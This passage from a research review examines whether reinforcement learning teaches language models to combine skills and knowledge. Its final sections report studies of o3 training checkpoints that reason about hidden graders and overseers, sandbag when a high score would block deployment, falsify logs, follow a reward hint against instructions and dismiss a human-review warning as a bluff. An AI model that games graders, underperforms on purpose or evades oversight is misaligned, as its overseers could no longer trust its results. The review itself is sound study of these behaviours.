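Differences in difficulty may explain this. The algorithms in both studies make several attempts at each problem and compare their scores, so they learn nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per problem, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a model that succeeds on 15% of attempts will solve about 93% of problems at least once. That falls to about 15% of problems for a model that succeeds 1% of the time, and to fewer than 2% for one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. Yuan's model began with pairs, which it could already solve occasionally, while Krishnamurthy's began with problems of at least three parts. If the version without two-part examples almost never solved one, reinforcement learning had almost no correct answers to learn from.

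Yuan's model may also have gained some initial ability to nest functions during pretraining, since nested functions are common in computer code and Llama would have been trained on a lot of code. The researchers made sure that the model hadn't seen their particular functions before, but they could not remove its general familiarity with nesting.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further than Krishnamurthy and colleagues. In workshop slides on experiments with small programs, they report that models learned to combine steps during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning maintained this ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. A handful of examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, but ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect.

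This could help explain why rejection fine-tuning on pairs did so little in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. That method keeps any attempt with the right final answer, even if the model reached it by luck or a shortcut. But Ma and Anand's claim that reinforcement learning adds no depth conflicts with the other studies. Yuan's model practised on problems with two functions and then solved problems with four, and He's models practised on problems of length 5 to 10 and improved on lengths up to 30. He and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on correct worked solutions generated by a program. It did well at the trained lengths, but its performance dropped sharply on longer problems, where reinforcement learning held up better.

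| Study | Practice in reinforcement learning | Result on combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Near zero for three or more functions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Pairs of functions | 27% for three functions, about 15% for four |
| Sun and colleagues | Two mathematical skills, separately | Little or no gain for most pairings |
| He and colleagues | Single operations | Little or no gain |
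| He and colleagues | Sequences of operations | Clear gains, including on longer sequences |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Three to five parts, after supervised two-part examples | Substantial gains |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Three to five parts, without such examples | No gain |

Most of these results fit one explanation. A model must already combine skills occasionally before reinforcement learning begins, having learned to from pretraining or worked examples, and its training problems must reward combining them. Reinforcement learning can then make the occasional success reliable and extend it to somewhat longer problems. Ma and Anand's result doesn't fit the last part, and the code simulations in *RL Grokking Recipe* show that some combinations are easy enough for a model to manage without having practised them.

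### New abilities or better choices?

These studies belong to a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more often. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning usually improves a model's score on a single attempt. But as Yuan and colleagues explain, other researchers had found that the trained model's lead over the original narrows as k grows, because the original eventually finds many of the same answers. Those researchers concluded that training mainly reorders the answers a model could already produce.

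Yuan and colleagues found the same narrowing on problems with one or two functions, which their model could often solve before reinforcement learning if it had enough attempts. On harder problems, the gap widened with more attempts. For five nested functions, the model trained on single functions and pairs led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with roughly a thousand. They argue that earlier studies tested models on problems that left little to learn.

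Their result shows that a practical number of extra attempts would not make up for the training. It doesn't settle whether the ability is new, because a language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability. If training raised the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of success within 1,024 attempts would rise from about 1% to 64%. One could call that a new ability or a very large increase in how often the model uses an old one.

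Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked in more detail at what changes in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They sorted Countdown solutions by pattern, so 9/3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C. They then removed from the training data every puzzle with that pattern or one of its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, Qwen2.5 1.5B could use the missing patterns correctly. The test puzzles were no larger than the training puzzles, so the model had not simply learned to repeat a familiar procedure more times.

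The original model could already write expressions with these patterns, but it very rarely used them on puzzles they would solve, even with 512 times the training budget. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly taught it when to use them. For knowledge integration, that may be more important than learning new patterns, since an agent can have every fact it needs and still fail to use the right one.

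Some patterns remained difficult. To make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, a player can write 6/(1 − 3/4). A model that writes this from left to right has to commit to dividing 6 before it has written the divisor. Park and colleagues found that the small model's answers were correct 61% of the time when they divided one number by an expression in the other three, and 88% of the time when they divided one pair by the other. The gap was smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters, at 80% and 91%. The researchers call this a lookahead bottleneck. They found no such bottleneck in a controlled comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that it comes from reinforcement learning rather than from the puzzles themselves.

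The payment agent's notes are similar, because they become useful only later. If reinforcement learning is slower to teach choices whose value depends on a later step, it may be slow to teach the agent to write notes.

### Two-part problems and the size of the model

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested composition on more ordinary mathematics, using a language model to join existing problems into chains. The first problem in one example asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. In the joined problem, this sum is X, Y is X − 6, and Y replaces a number in the second problem. The model being trained has to solve the first problem to find the number it needs for the second, and the grader checks only the final answer.

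The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen3 on either the 12,000 original problems or about 199,000 two-part problems made from them, using the same number of updates for both. They then tested the models on three-part problems, which neither group had been trained on.

| Model | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8B | 46.42% | 73.73% |
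| 14B | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30B (mixture of experts) | 58.49% | 78.38% |

With two-part training, the 4B model came within a percentage point of the 14B model without that training, and the 8B model scored higher than the same 14B model. These three models can be compared by size because they are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. The 30B model is a mixture of experts and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the fact that it scored lower than the 14B model isn't evidence that larger models combine steps less well.

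On this test, the kind of training made about as much difference as multiplying the number of parameters by three and a half. But the test closely resembled the two-part training, and the smaller model did not catch up on other tests. Averaged over six standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the 4B model scored 31.4% with two-part training, compared with 37.5% for the 14B model without it. On the two tests that covered many subjects, the 4B model scored 53.9% and the 14B model 61.1%. When Xu and colleagues trained the 4B model on one-part, two-part and three-part problems in turn, its average over the six tests rose to 36.4%, though it also received more training.

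Their control experiments, all on the 4B model, help to show what produced the gain. The first three described here used the same number of problems. On the six tests, the model scored 28.1% after training on ordinary problems and 30.3% after training on two-part ones. It scored only 24.8% when each training prompt contained two unconnected problems, and 28.0% when the problems were connected but the prompt gave the first answer. Neither a longer prompt nor seeing the intermediate number helped by itself, so the model benefited from having to find the number and then use it.

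The reward seems to have encouraged this as intended. Models reached the right final answer with the wrong intermediate number in only 0.43% of the attempts the researchers analysed. In this respect, the two-part problems resemble Ma and Anand's examples that no shortcut can solve. By contrast, a long task gives no such reward if an agent can finish it without using one step's result in another.

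### From one subject to another

Xu and colleagues also joined problems from different subjects, so that the answer to a physics problem supplied a number for a mathematics problem. They compared this with two simpler ways of adding physics to the training, again using the 4B model. The table gives the model's scores on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU-Pro).

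| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 23.3% | 43.7% | 58.6% |
| Mathematics and physics, mixed | 19.7% | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| Mathematics, then physics | 25.3% | 45.2% | 61.4% |
| Physics problems joined to mathematics problems | 32.4% | 46.6% | 62.7% |

Mixing the two subjects helped slightly with general questions but made the model worse at mathematics. Joining them produced the best results on all three tests, and also on questions about law, engineering and chemistry, which the joined problems did not cover. The joined set contained about 141,000 problems, far more than the mathematics set, so some of the gain may have come from greater variety. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 problems from several scientific subjects, joining raised the average over six tests from 23.0% to 25.7%.

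These results show that reinforcement learning can improve performance in subjects it didn't cover. They are weaker evidence on whether a model learns to use knowledge from one subject in another. The model only had to take a number from a physics answer and put it into an unrelated equation, so knowing physics didn't help it decide how to do the mathematics. The training also can't have taught it any law, so its better answers on law more likely came from reasoning more carefully or keeping better track of its conclusions.

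How much a model gains in a new subject seems to depend on what it already knows. Yuan and colleagues cite the Guru project, which found that reinforcement learning transfers better to subjects that were more common in pretraining. They suggest that models already have the basic skills in such subjects and need only learn to combine them. This would fit their Countdown result, where practice with strings did not help the model that lacked the arithmetic.

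OMEGA's results on harder versions of the same problems follow a similar pattern. After training on easy logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 7B improved by 53 percentage points on more complex ones. In geometry, where it started below 15%, it gained 31 points on problems like those it was trained on but only 8 on more complex ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that limited exposure to geometry in pretraining and the difficulty of reasoning about space in text may be among the reasons.

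If this is right, pretraining at scale supplies the skills in each subject, and reinforcement learning makes the model better at using them together. It would also mean that improvement across many subjects is weak evidence that a model integrates knowledge between them. A model that had learned to check its work could get better at both law and chemistry without ever using a fact about one to answer a question about the other.

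### Problems that don't name the skill

The hardest part of the payment repair is thinking of daylight saving time when it appears nowhere in the database. Most of these experiments leave that part out. A nested function contains the labels of the functions to apply, and a two-part mathematics problem includes the connection between its parts. A Countdown player has to find the right expression, but is given the numbers and the four operations it can use.

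He and colleagues included a test that comes somewhat closer. They took models that had practised composed tasks and gave them problems about scheduling clinical appointments or travelling around a galaxy. To solve these, a model had to recognise that an everyday description matched one of the trees or networks it had practised with. They also tested structures in several dimensions, which required new calculations. Training on composed tasks improved performance on these problems only modestly. So a model can become good at carrying out a sequence of operations without becoming much better at recognising where they apply.

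The tasks are also short. In nearly all of them, the model writes a single response and the grader scores it immediately. Even the longest of He's problems, with 30 operations, is much simpler than a day of software engineering, where an agent sees the effects of its actions and may fill its context window several times. He and colleagues ran a small trial on requests that need several calls to software tools. Again, practice on single calls transferred poorly to multiple calls, while practice on multiple calls helped with both. But the model was still given a list of available tools and a request that called for them.

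Short tasks have the advantage of giving reinforcement learning frequent successes to learn from. These designs can't show whether long tasks provide enough successes that depend on combining facts.

### Knowing and doing

A model may even identify the best action and then take a different one, as Gemma2 27B sometimes did in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. Some of the puzzle experiments show how reinforcement learning affects this kind of failure.

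The clearest case comes from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who taught a model two methods for two kinds of problem. Working forwards suits problems where the model knows the starting number and applies a series of operations to it. Undoing the operations from the end suits problems where the model knows the result and has to find the starting number. The supervised examples used the two methods at random, so the model learned both but not when to use each. On problems of six to nine steps, it got 47.0% right.

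Reinforcement learning on problems of that length raised this to 95.7%. The model learned to match the method to the problem within about 40 training steps, then kept getting better at carrying out each method. When the researchers trained it only on problems of two to five steps, it still got better at choosing a method, but reached only 60.0% on the longer problems. Models that had learned just one method ended at 50.8% and 58.3%, and made almost no progress on problems their method didn't suit. Reinforcement learning thus taught the model to use the methods it already had, but did not teach models a method they lacked.

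This gap is narrower than Gemma's. Krishnamurthy's model had never learned which method was better, while Gemma's output already included the figures that showed which option to choose. The puzzle also had only two methods, and every training problem rewarded choosing correctly between them. A model with thousands of skills would rarely get such direct practice at choosing among them.

Models trained with reinforcement learning can still fail to use skills they have. Sun and colleagues examined wrong answers by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, on problems that ask for the rank of a matrix (the number of its rows that are independent). The model could carry out the standard procedure for finding the rank. But as the matrices got larger, the share of its reasoning that consisted of calculation fell from about 65% to less than 40%, and it guessed more. Its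 calculations were more often correct on the larger matrices than on the smaller ones. So the model got answers wrong partly because it had stopped using a procedure it could apply accurately.

Training can also make this worse. In another OMEGA experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on matrix-rank problems that a familiar method could solve. Its accuracy on these problems rose by 56 percentage points, but its accuracy on matrix-rank problems that called for a different approach fell from about 70% to about 40%. The narrow-rules hypothesis predicts this kind of loss, because the reward strengthened one method and did nothing to maintain the other.

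## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

Most of the experiments on reinforcement learning used small models and short puzzles. According to the scale hypothesis, a larger model trained on more text will combine its knowledge better even if nothing else about its training changes. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) makes the most rigorous case for this. It argues that as a model gets better at predicting text, it must also get better at combining skills, including skills that never appeared together in its training data.

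### From better prediction to combined skills

Their theory starts from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs. For a family of models called Chinchilla, the law is

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where L is the average prediction error per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. No model can avoid the error of 1.61, because a person could continue most sentences in several ways. The other two terms are excess error, which falls as the model and its training data grow. By this formula, a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens has a total error of 2.05, of which 0.44 is excess. Multiplying both numbers by ten lowers the total by only 11%, to 1.83, but halves the excess.

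The excess matters because it includes prediction errors caused by misinterpreting the text. Arora and Goyal use a classic example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives equal probability to "they" meaning the demonstrators will make avoidable errors when it predicts the text that follows.

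The theory's three main assumptions are that understanding a piece of text takes some number of skills, k, drawn at random from a very large set, that simple multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the text, and that the model's average error on these questions closely tracks its excess error.

Suppose that a model fails on a share θ of texts. These failures could be anywhere, so they might all involve the same few skills. But every skill appears in many texts, each time alongside different ones, so a small set of failed texts can't include most of the uses of many skills at once. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a share 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ whenever

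H(θ) < kθ × [αβ log β + (1 − αβ) log((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))],

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). The left side reflects how many ways there are to choose which texts fail. The right side reflects how unlikely it is that random mixing would concentrate the failures on a share α of the skills.

They extend this to pairs of skills by joining the texts in twos and treating each pair of skills as a single skill. A joined text counts as a failure if the model fails on either half, so the share of failures can double. If the excess error then halves, the guarantee for pairs matches the earlier one for single skills. The table applies their formula to texts that take eight skills each. It gives the highest error rate that the theorem allows for at least 80% of skills, pairs or groups of four.

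| Texts the model fails on | Single skills | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 98% | No guarantee |
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |

A tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the excess error, which moves a model down one row. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens performs well on most of 10,000 single skills. After three tenfold increases, it would perform equally well on most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups, so the larger model's 10 trillion training tokens could include only a tiny fraction of them.

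The theory is a serious answer to the selection argument's premise about numbers. If it is right, a model can handle most combinations without practising each one and without reinforcement learning. But the theory assumes that error on new text keeps falling, without explaining how a model achieves this. Wang and colleagues' small transformers fitted their training data almost perfectly long before they succeeded on new combinations, so low error on familiar text isn't enough.

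The guarantee also leaves out some combinations of skills, and Arora and Goyal acknowledge that a model may never learn many of those. Their theory allows for separate bodies of text on subjects such as finance or coding, but it can't predict how fast error will fall in each. Competence in the theory means only answering questions about a passage that already combines the skills.

### Writing with several skills at once

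Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested whether chatbots could produce combinations as well as understand them. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and modus ponens, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to use all the skills in a few sentences about the topic. The prompt defined each skill and gave an example, and the model could revise its first answer. A second model then gave points for each skill used, staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length.

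There are about 79 million possible sets of five skills, or 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, so a model can't rely on having seen the right answer. Most models already struggled with three skills, while GPT-4, the best model tested, did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimate from word frequencies in large collections of text that at least a third of GPT-4's successes with five skills used a combination of skills and topic absent from its training data.

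Larger models could generally combine more skills, as the theory predicts, but there were exceptions. Falcon-180B-Chat did worse than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, although it had more than twice as many parameters and ranked higher on a popular leaderboard. Yu and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their models to do well on the leaderboard in ways that weakened more general skills. Xwin-LM-70B did noticeably better than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Both started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them afterwards.

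### Successive releases

Multi-hop questions are a closer test of integration than *Skill-Mix*, which lists the skills to use, because the model has to find the link between the facts itself. The newest models are much better at answering these questions without written reasoning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although it still fails on some questions.

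A higher score may also come from shortcuts, such as associating "Imagine" with Yoko Ono because both appear in the same documents. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data. This precaution matters most when comparing generations, since a newer model may have been trained on more text and so learned more shortcuts.

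Even if Astra does join facts better than Sol, the comparison can't show why, because successive releases can differ in size, training text and amount of reinforcement learning all at once. Wang and colleagues' transformers needed a second copy of each fact in their upper layers, and a larger network could have more room for these copies. Different text could give the model more practice at using facts as the second step of an inference. More reinforcement learning could make it better at using connections it already had. Nobody outside OpenAI can make one of these changes without the others.

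The models improved without writing out their reasoning, which is some reason to favour scale as the explanation. Reinforcement learning on difficult problems usually rewards answers that follow a long chain of thought, so a gain in unwritten reasoning looks more like a product of pretraining. But reinforcement learning changes the same parameters, so it could improve unwritten reasoning too.

Comparing two model sizes from the same release only partly isolates the effect of size. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, but treats the comparison as observational because the data used in later training may differ along with the base model's capacity.

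### Recognising a test

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow better comparisons because developers often publish several sizes of a model, along with the base version from before any later training. Researchers have used these models to study evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that involves telling a test from ordinary use.

Laine and colleagues published an early and influential test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the dataset covers seven components of situational awareness, one of which asks a model to classify short texts as coming from evaluation or deployment. Later researchers have often used a set of 400 prompts from this component. One of these prompts just asks for a lecture on a project planning method.

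Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the 400 prompts to look for a signal inside models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they subtracted a model's average internal activity on prompts that suggested real use from its average activity on prompts that suggested a test. They used the difference as a probe and measured how well it sorted the 400 prompts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real-use prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect sorting.

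The best probe in each model generally did better as the models grew, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe the trend as a power law. If this is right, the ability to recognise tests grows predictably with model size. The evidence for such a precise curve is thin. Without the Qwen models, which the researchers excluded, their list has five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS. Only Gemma has enough sizes to show the shape of a curve within one family. Choosing the best layer may also favour larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score.

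The researchers excluded Qwen because its signal did not rise with size. They suggest that Qwen's developers may have trained it on benchmark questions. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the power law did not hold in a test on 11 models from three families, including Qwen 2.5. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the signal rose and fell irregularly or weakened as size increased, and two checks found no evidence that simple memorisation was responsible.

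All of Chaudhary and colleagues' models had also been through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, included base versions in their study of 37 open-weight models from seven families. They used the same kind of probe on prompts from the same dataset, with these results for Gemma 3:

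| Gemma 3 | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.761 | 0.772 | 0.696 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.680 | 0.755 | 0.810 |

The signal rose with size only in the tuned versions. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a rule, but they show how researchers who test only tuned models could attribute an effect to size alone when it also depends on later training.

### What instruction tuning adds

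In their main test, Nayan and colleagues asked each model to read 500 chat transcripts and judge whether each came from an evaluation. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07. At that rate, tuning improved AUROC as much as making a model 5 to 270 times larger would.

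The paper concludes that training matters more than scale. That conclusion depends partly on the range of sizes compared, since going from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion) would add about 0.13, which is similar to the effect of tuning. But the comparison of base and tuned versions is cleaner than the comparison across sizes, because it holds size and pretraining fixed.

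Instruction tuning can include both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show which one matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the stages separately in the Olmo models and found that the internal signal was already present in the base models, grew with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

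It is also unclear whether tuning taught the models to recognise tests. Nayan and colleagues ran a second experiment with 5,733 prompts, in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual conversation. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had gained the most from tuning, fell to about chance, from 0.676 to 0.508 and from 0.644 to 0.491 respectively. They had been labelling almost anything formatted like a benchmark as a test. A model with only 1 billion parameters scored highest, at 0.622, and scores on the transcripts did not predict scores on these prompts.

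Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a narrow rule about format in those two models. Another reason for doubt is that the best probe score was higher after tuning in only four of the 11 pairs of base and tuned models that Nayan and colleagues list. Tuning may have made the models better at answering a question about tests without giving them a better internal sense of when they were being tested.

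### Predicting success

A model's knowledge of its own abilities is more directly useful. For example, the payment agent should use this knowledge to check whether it can finish the repair before it starts changing the table.

Early evidence suggested that this kind of self-knowledge would grow with scale. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time on answers it considers 70% likely. Larger models were also better at judging their own proposed answers. Models could be trained to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one, but this ability carried over only partly to new tasks, where the models were poorly calibrated.

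*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. Claude was the exception, as its newer models were less overconfident and apparently better at telling the tasks apart.

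In a second experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine contracts. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a task and cost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that knew its abilities perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident despite its failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made more money, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

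The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too optimistic. Gemma2 27B in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, by contrast, did not act on its own estimates.

A third experiment used longer software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models tested could tell success from failure significantly better at the end than after the first step. Models trained to reason did no better than the others, which is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on hard problems automatically improves self-knowledge. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

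*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found similar limits when models had to predict other things about their own responses, such as whether they would refuse a request. Performance did not rise consistently with model size. When asked to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, nearly all models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

Scale may help less with predicting a model's own failures than with other skills, because pretraining does not reward knowing them. A model can learn from pretraining text which programming tasks are hard for people or were hard for earlier models. But the text does not record which tasks this particular model will fail, and the model can predict the text well without knowing. Arora and Goyal's theory guarantees competence only on text like the training data, so it gives no reason to expect this knowledge to improve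 at the same rate as other skills.

### Which factors stay fixed

The comparisons in this table differ in how well they separate size from training.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Base and tuned versions (Nayan and colleagues) | Size and pretraining | All later training together |
| Xwin-LM-70B and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat (Yu and colleagues) | Size and base model | All later training together |
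| Qwen3 with thinking on or off (Nayan and colleagues) | The whole model | Whether it reasons before answering |
| Sizes of Gemma 3 (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Family and use of instruction tuning | Size, and possibly training data |
| Successive Claude models (Barkan and colleagues) | Developer | Possibly size, data and reinforcement learning |

Turning on thinking changed Qwen3's AUROC by less than 0.015 at every size, so extra reasoning at the time of use didn't help it recognise tests. Both settings use the same parameters, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which developers often use to teach models to reason.

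None of these comparisons varies the amount of reinforcement learning while holding everything else fixed. *Composition-RL* came closer in mathematics, where training on two-part problems let a 4B model nearly match a 14B model on one test. A similar study of self-knowledge would have to follow one model through its training.

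## Self-knowledge measured at successive points in training

Checkpoints from a single run of reinforcement learning have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so any difference between an early one and a late one must come from the reinforcement learning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares early and late checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The checkpoints come from part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, before the model had any safety training.

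### What o3 began to write about

The researchers ran the checkpoints on alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it might lie, cheat or deceive its developers, and on capability tests made up of hard engineering tasks. They measured how often the model's chain of thought mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. On the alignment tests, this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, although OpenAI had not trained the model on tasks of this kind. The rate stayed at zero on the capability tests, so the model had not just learned to mention alignment tests everywhere.

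A broader category of reasoning, called metagaming, became more common on both kinds of test. In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A language model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt. In an impossible coding task, for example, o3 considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. When a prompt told it not to use code for intermediate calculations, it considered whether anyone would see the code it ran during its private reasoning. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and even if its guesses are wrong.

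Over the same period, o3 did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when researchers asked it to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that its propensity may have changed rather than its ability. If so, reinforcement learning had little effect on what o3 could recognise when asked, but made it much more likely to bring up the subject unasked. This distinction is close to the one between recalling a fact and integrating it.

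Integration also requires a model to act on the subjects it raises. In one test, o3 privately answered a survey that would affect what powers it received later, then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board that would refuse those powers if the answers seemed too power-seeking. The model increasingly reasoned about oversight as training went on, but the share of runs in which it misbehaved fluctuated and ended about where it began.

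### Longer reasoning and different incentives

A model that writes more has more chances to mention a grader. To check whether this explained the rise in metagaming, the researchers looked at a test in which an agent records readings above a permitted limit and faces pressure to falsify its logs. Metagaming rose steadily on this test while the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant.

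Another check varied the incentives in a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Both versions of the prompt mentioned the evaluation, but in one, a score above a certain threshold would block o3's deployment, and in the other, a score below the threshold would. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about the evaluation only in the first version, which gave it a reason to do badly.

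A narrow rule such as "comment on the evaluation whenever the prompt mentions one" would have produced a rise in both versions. The result makes more sense if the model considered the evaluation when doing so might change its answer. In the reversed version, answering correctly was both the obvious choice and the way to secure deployment, so the model had little to think about. Similarly, in I. J. Good's theorem, a fact has value to an agent only if it could change the agent's choice.

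Counting this kind of reasoning is difficult because o3's vocabulary changed during training. It used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them for graders and overseers outside the scenario. It also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose label for anything to do with AI safety or testing. (Redwood Research studies AI safety.) The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms because a simple search for "reward" or "test" would have missed them. The change also showed in the model's behaviour, as it increasingly searched its environment for a grader.

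### What later training changed

OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. The effects on metagaming differed widely between tests.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
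| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The model may have appeared to succeed on the log test because it learned to be honest for good reasons, or only because it learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. A model can get through safety training by adjusting its guess about what the grader wants, because a correct guess earns the same reward as honesty. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also saw models reason more about reward when OpenAI gave them more capability training after safety training.

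### A hint about the reward

Alignment tests are complicated, and a model may reason about many things at once. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler setting for studying the same o3 checkpoints. The model must output a number, and a field in the prompt hints that odd numbers will earn a reward. This hint conflicts with the direct instruction. The "gaming rate" is how often the model follows the hint.

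The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It was responding to what the field's name meant, and not just to how conspicuous the hint was. The model did not follow the hint when the researchers called the field "cost", "loss" or "evaluation" instead of "reward", but over the course of training it became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade". When the researchers encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

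However, the model made much less use of other relevant information. It sometimes followed the hint even after being told in the prompt that this would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it. When the prompt gave a percentage of responses that reviewers would check, the model took some account of it, but it still sometimes followed the hint when a check was almost certain. The researchers then told it that a human would read its reasoning if it broke the instruction. In some runs, the model argued that this must be a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review. It seems to have looked for reasons to do what the reward favoured, whereas an agent that used all the relevant information would have given the warning more weight.

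A common reaction to o3's reasoning was that the model only wanted reward within the current episode, which would make it less worrying than a schemer. In the discussion below the post, one commenter argues that a schemer would avoid such an obvious hack because it reveals misalignment. The reply is that o3 had not yet been trained to appear well behaved, so it had no reason to avoid getting caught. On this view, nobody can currently tell from o3's long and tangled reasoning whether it wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, although the model was probably not capable enough to pursue a hidden long-term goal coherently.

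### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model's behaviour may have little to do with what it writes about graders. A better test is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with four checkpoints from the same o3 training run. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

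The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but models often do not take such statements at face value. In one trial, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and wrote the code that the user would prefer. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method Hu and colleagues used to teach models that Claude cheats. The documents described only what various parties prefer, not how any AI system behaves, so a model could not change its behaviour just by imitating them.

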